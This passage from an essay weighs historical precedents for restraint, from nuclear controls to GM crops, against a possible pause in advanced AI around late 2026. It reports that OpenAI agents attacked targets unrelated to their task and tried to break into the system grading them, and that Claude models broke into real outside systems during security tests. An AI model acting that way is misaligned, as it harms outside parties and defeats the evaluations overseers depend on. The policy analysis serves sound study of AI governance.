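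The same essay describes an attempt at restraint that backfired. Starting in 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to withhold their findings on nuclear fission. Soviet physicists noticed that papers had stopped appearing in an American journal, took this to confirm that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow to act. An AI company that stops publishing could alert its rivals in the same way.

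Michael Vermeer of RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them because influential people had proposed them as models and because they differed from one another. He asked how dangerous each one was, whether it had military uses, how hard it was to develop, and whether it depended on physical things that governments could control.

Vermeer found that nuclear controls relied on tracking fissile material and weapons tests, and that American export limits on encryption failed to keep it from determined users because software is easy to copy. Scientists followed the moratorium on recombinant DNA because they were a small group who agreed on the risk. He concluded that a moratorium on AI would probably fail without a similar consensus, though an alarming incident might create one.

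Four well-known cases cannot show how often controls succeed. Vermeer also treated biological weapons as separate from genetic engineering, which allowed him to describe genetic engineering as having no military use. That leaves out the Soviet programme, the clearest example of a state secretly continuing research that looked civilian. His prediction about incidents has been half right so far. The attack by OpenAI's agents helped persuade Amodei to support slower development, but it did not lead to a moratorium.

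Other researchers have asked how often people refrain from developing a technology. Matthijs Maas argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how common restraint is because they seldom notice technologies nobody built. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace listed valuable technologies that people had delayed, including nuclear power, GM foods and human cloning. American regulators held back vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year.

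These examples refute the claim that people always build whatever is useful. They do not show how likely restraint is, because Maas and Grace looked for technologies that people had slowed or abandoned and did not count the tempting ones that people went on to develop. The vaccine is an awkward example for advocates of a pause, since many people may have died because of that delay.

Nuclear weapons are a better precedent for restraint under strong military pressure. In the 1960s President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade. Vermeer, drawing on earlier work by Maas, reports that only ten countries have ever built or acquired them, including South Africa, which gave its weapons up. But nuclear controls mostly stopped additional countries from getting the bomb. They did not stop the leading powers from developing it further, so they are better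 evidence that the number of AI developers can be limited than that the most advanced ones can be halted.

### Nanotechnology in 2000 and AI in late 2026

The dangers Bill Joy feared from molecular nanotechnology depended on machines that nobody could build. AI in late 2026 differs from molecular nanotechnology in most of the ways that matter for precaution.

| | Molecular nanotechnology in 2000 | Advanced AI in late 2026 |
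|---|---|---|
| Does the hazard exist? | No | Partly. Agents have attacked real systems, but superintelligence does not exist |
| Who could build it? | Nobody yet. Joy expected small groups to manage it eventually | A few companies with vast numbers of chips |
| Military and commercial value | Promised only | Already large |
| Could people undo a failure? | Not if a replicator escaped | Often for a model on a company's own computers, but not once others have its files |
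| Could researchers test it safely? | They had only calculations and simulations | Yes for many questions, but some tests have done harm |
| Public opinion | Few people knew much about it | Widespread awareness and support for limits |

The incident at OpenAI is the clearest evidence that part of the hazard exists. According to Amodei, a large group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents tried to break into the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His prediction is a forecast, but Joy had no comparable incident to extrapolate from.

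Anthropic had similar, less severe incidents. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation but had connected them to the internet by mistake. The models discounted signs that the systems were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

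These cases partly meet Andreessen's request for a testable hypothesis. Researchers can test whether an agent stays within its instructions, and some agents have failed. The failures do not show that a future system would escape human control permanently, just as the death of caterpillars on a pollen-dusted leaf did not show that monarch butterflies were in danger. To estimate the larger risk, researchers also need to know how capable future systems will be and how well people can contain them.

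AI's part in its own development makes that harder. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI's contribution alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Unlike the self-copying of Drexler's replicator, which happened only in a thought experiment, this feedback can already be measured, although humans still supervise the work.

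The need for chips gives governments a means of control that Joy did not expect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that independent auditors check how AI companies use their computing power. In their example, a company uses 64% of it to make models more capable. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement by AI, by about a year. Inspectors would have far fewer sites to visit than under Joy's plan, which covered laboratories in three broad fields.

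A pause is difficult because the companies building advanced AI are in rival countries. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A year-long pause in the United States alone could therefore erase the country's entire lead. Lifland accepts this but would still have the United States pause immediately to show China it was serious, try to negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume as slowly as possible if that failed.

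Restraint on germline editing has mostly held because few parents need it, and Nixon gave up weapons that American commanders hardly wanted. AI is already valuable to companies and armies, so these precedents offer little reassurance that a pause would last. The European halt on GM crops did restrain a profitable industry, but European farmers gave up little and American farmers kept growing them. The European Parliament has since approved looser rules. *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) calls this the most radical change in three decades.

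Reversibility depends on who holds a model's files. A company can correct or switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, as a manufacturer can recall a sunscreen. If it publishes the files, or a thief takes them, other people can keep copies indefinitely. Vermeer's history of encryption suggests that export controls would not recover those copies. So Anthropic's better security could matter more than the few days its delay gained.

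Researchers can also collect much better evidence about AI than the Foresight Institute could about replicators. They can give thousands of copies of a model the same task, change one instruction and compare the results. Søren Holm and John Harris's worry that precaution prevents people from learning is therefore a weaker objection to a halt confined to more powerful systems. But the institute's letter, as Faisal quotes it, says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods can ensure the safety of more capable systems.

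Testing is also less safe than it was. The break-ins that Anthropic reported happened during tests, because the tests were set up incorrectly. AI developers can safely proceed in stages, as biologists did after Asilomar, only while containment improves at least as fast as the models, and these incidents suggest that it may not.

Public opinion favours caution about AI more clearly than it did about nanotechnology, which most British adults had not heard of in 2004. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute published with its 2025 statement, 64% of Americans thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute was campaigning for that position, and agreeing with a survey question takes much less commitment than changing a vote.

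Campaigners for an AI pause have looked to the GM protests for a way to turn such opinions into policy. The study *Go Mobilize* draws on 70 to 80 hours of reading about the history of GM crops and a survey of six historians. Its author, who had joined several AI protests, spent only another ten hours on what the history might mean for AI and was less confident about those conclusions. European shoppers could hurt GM food companies by not buying their products, and supermarkets quickly responded. People who refuse to use a chatbot have much less influence over a company that sells AI to other businesses and governments, or uses its best model in its own laboratory.
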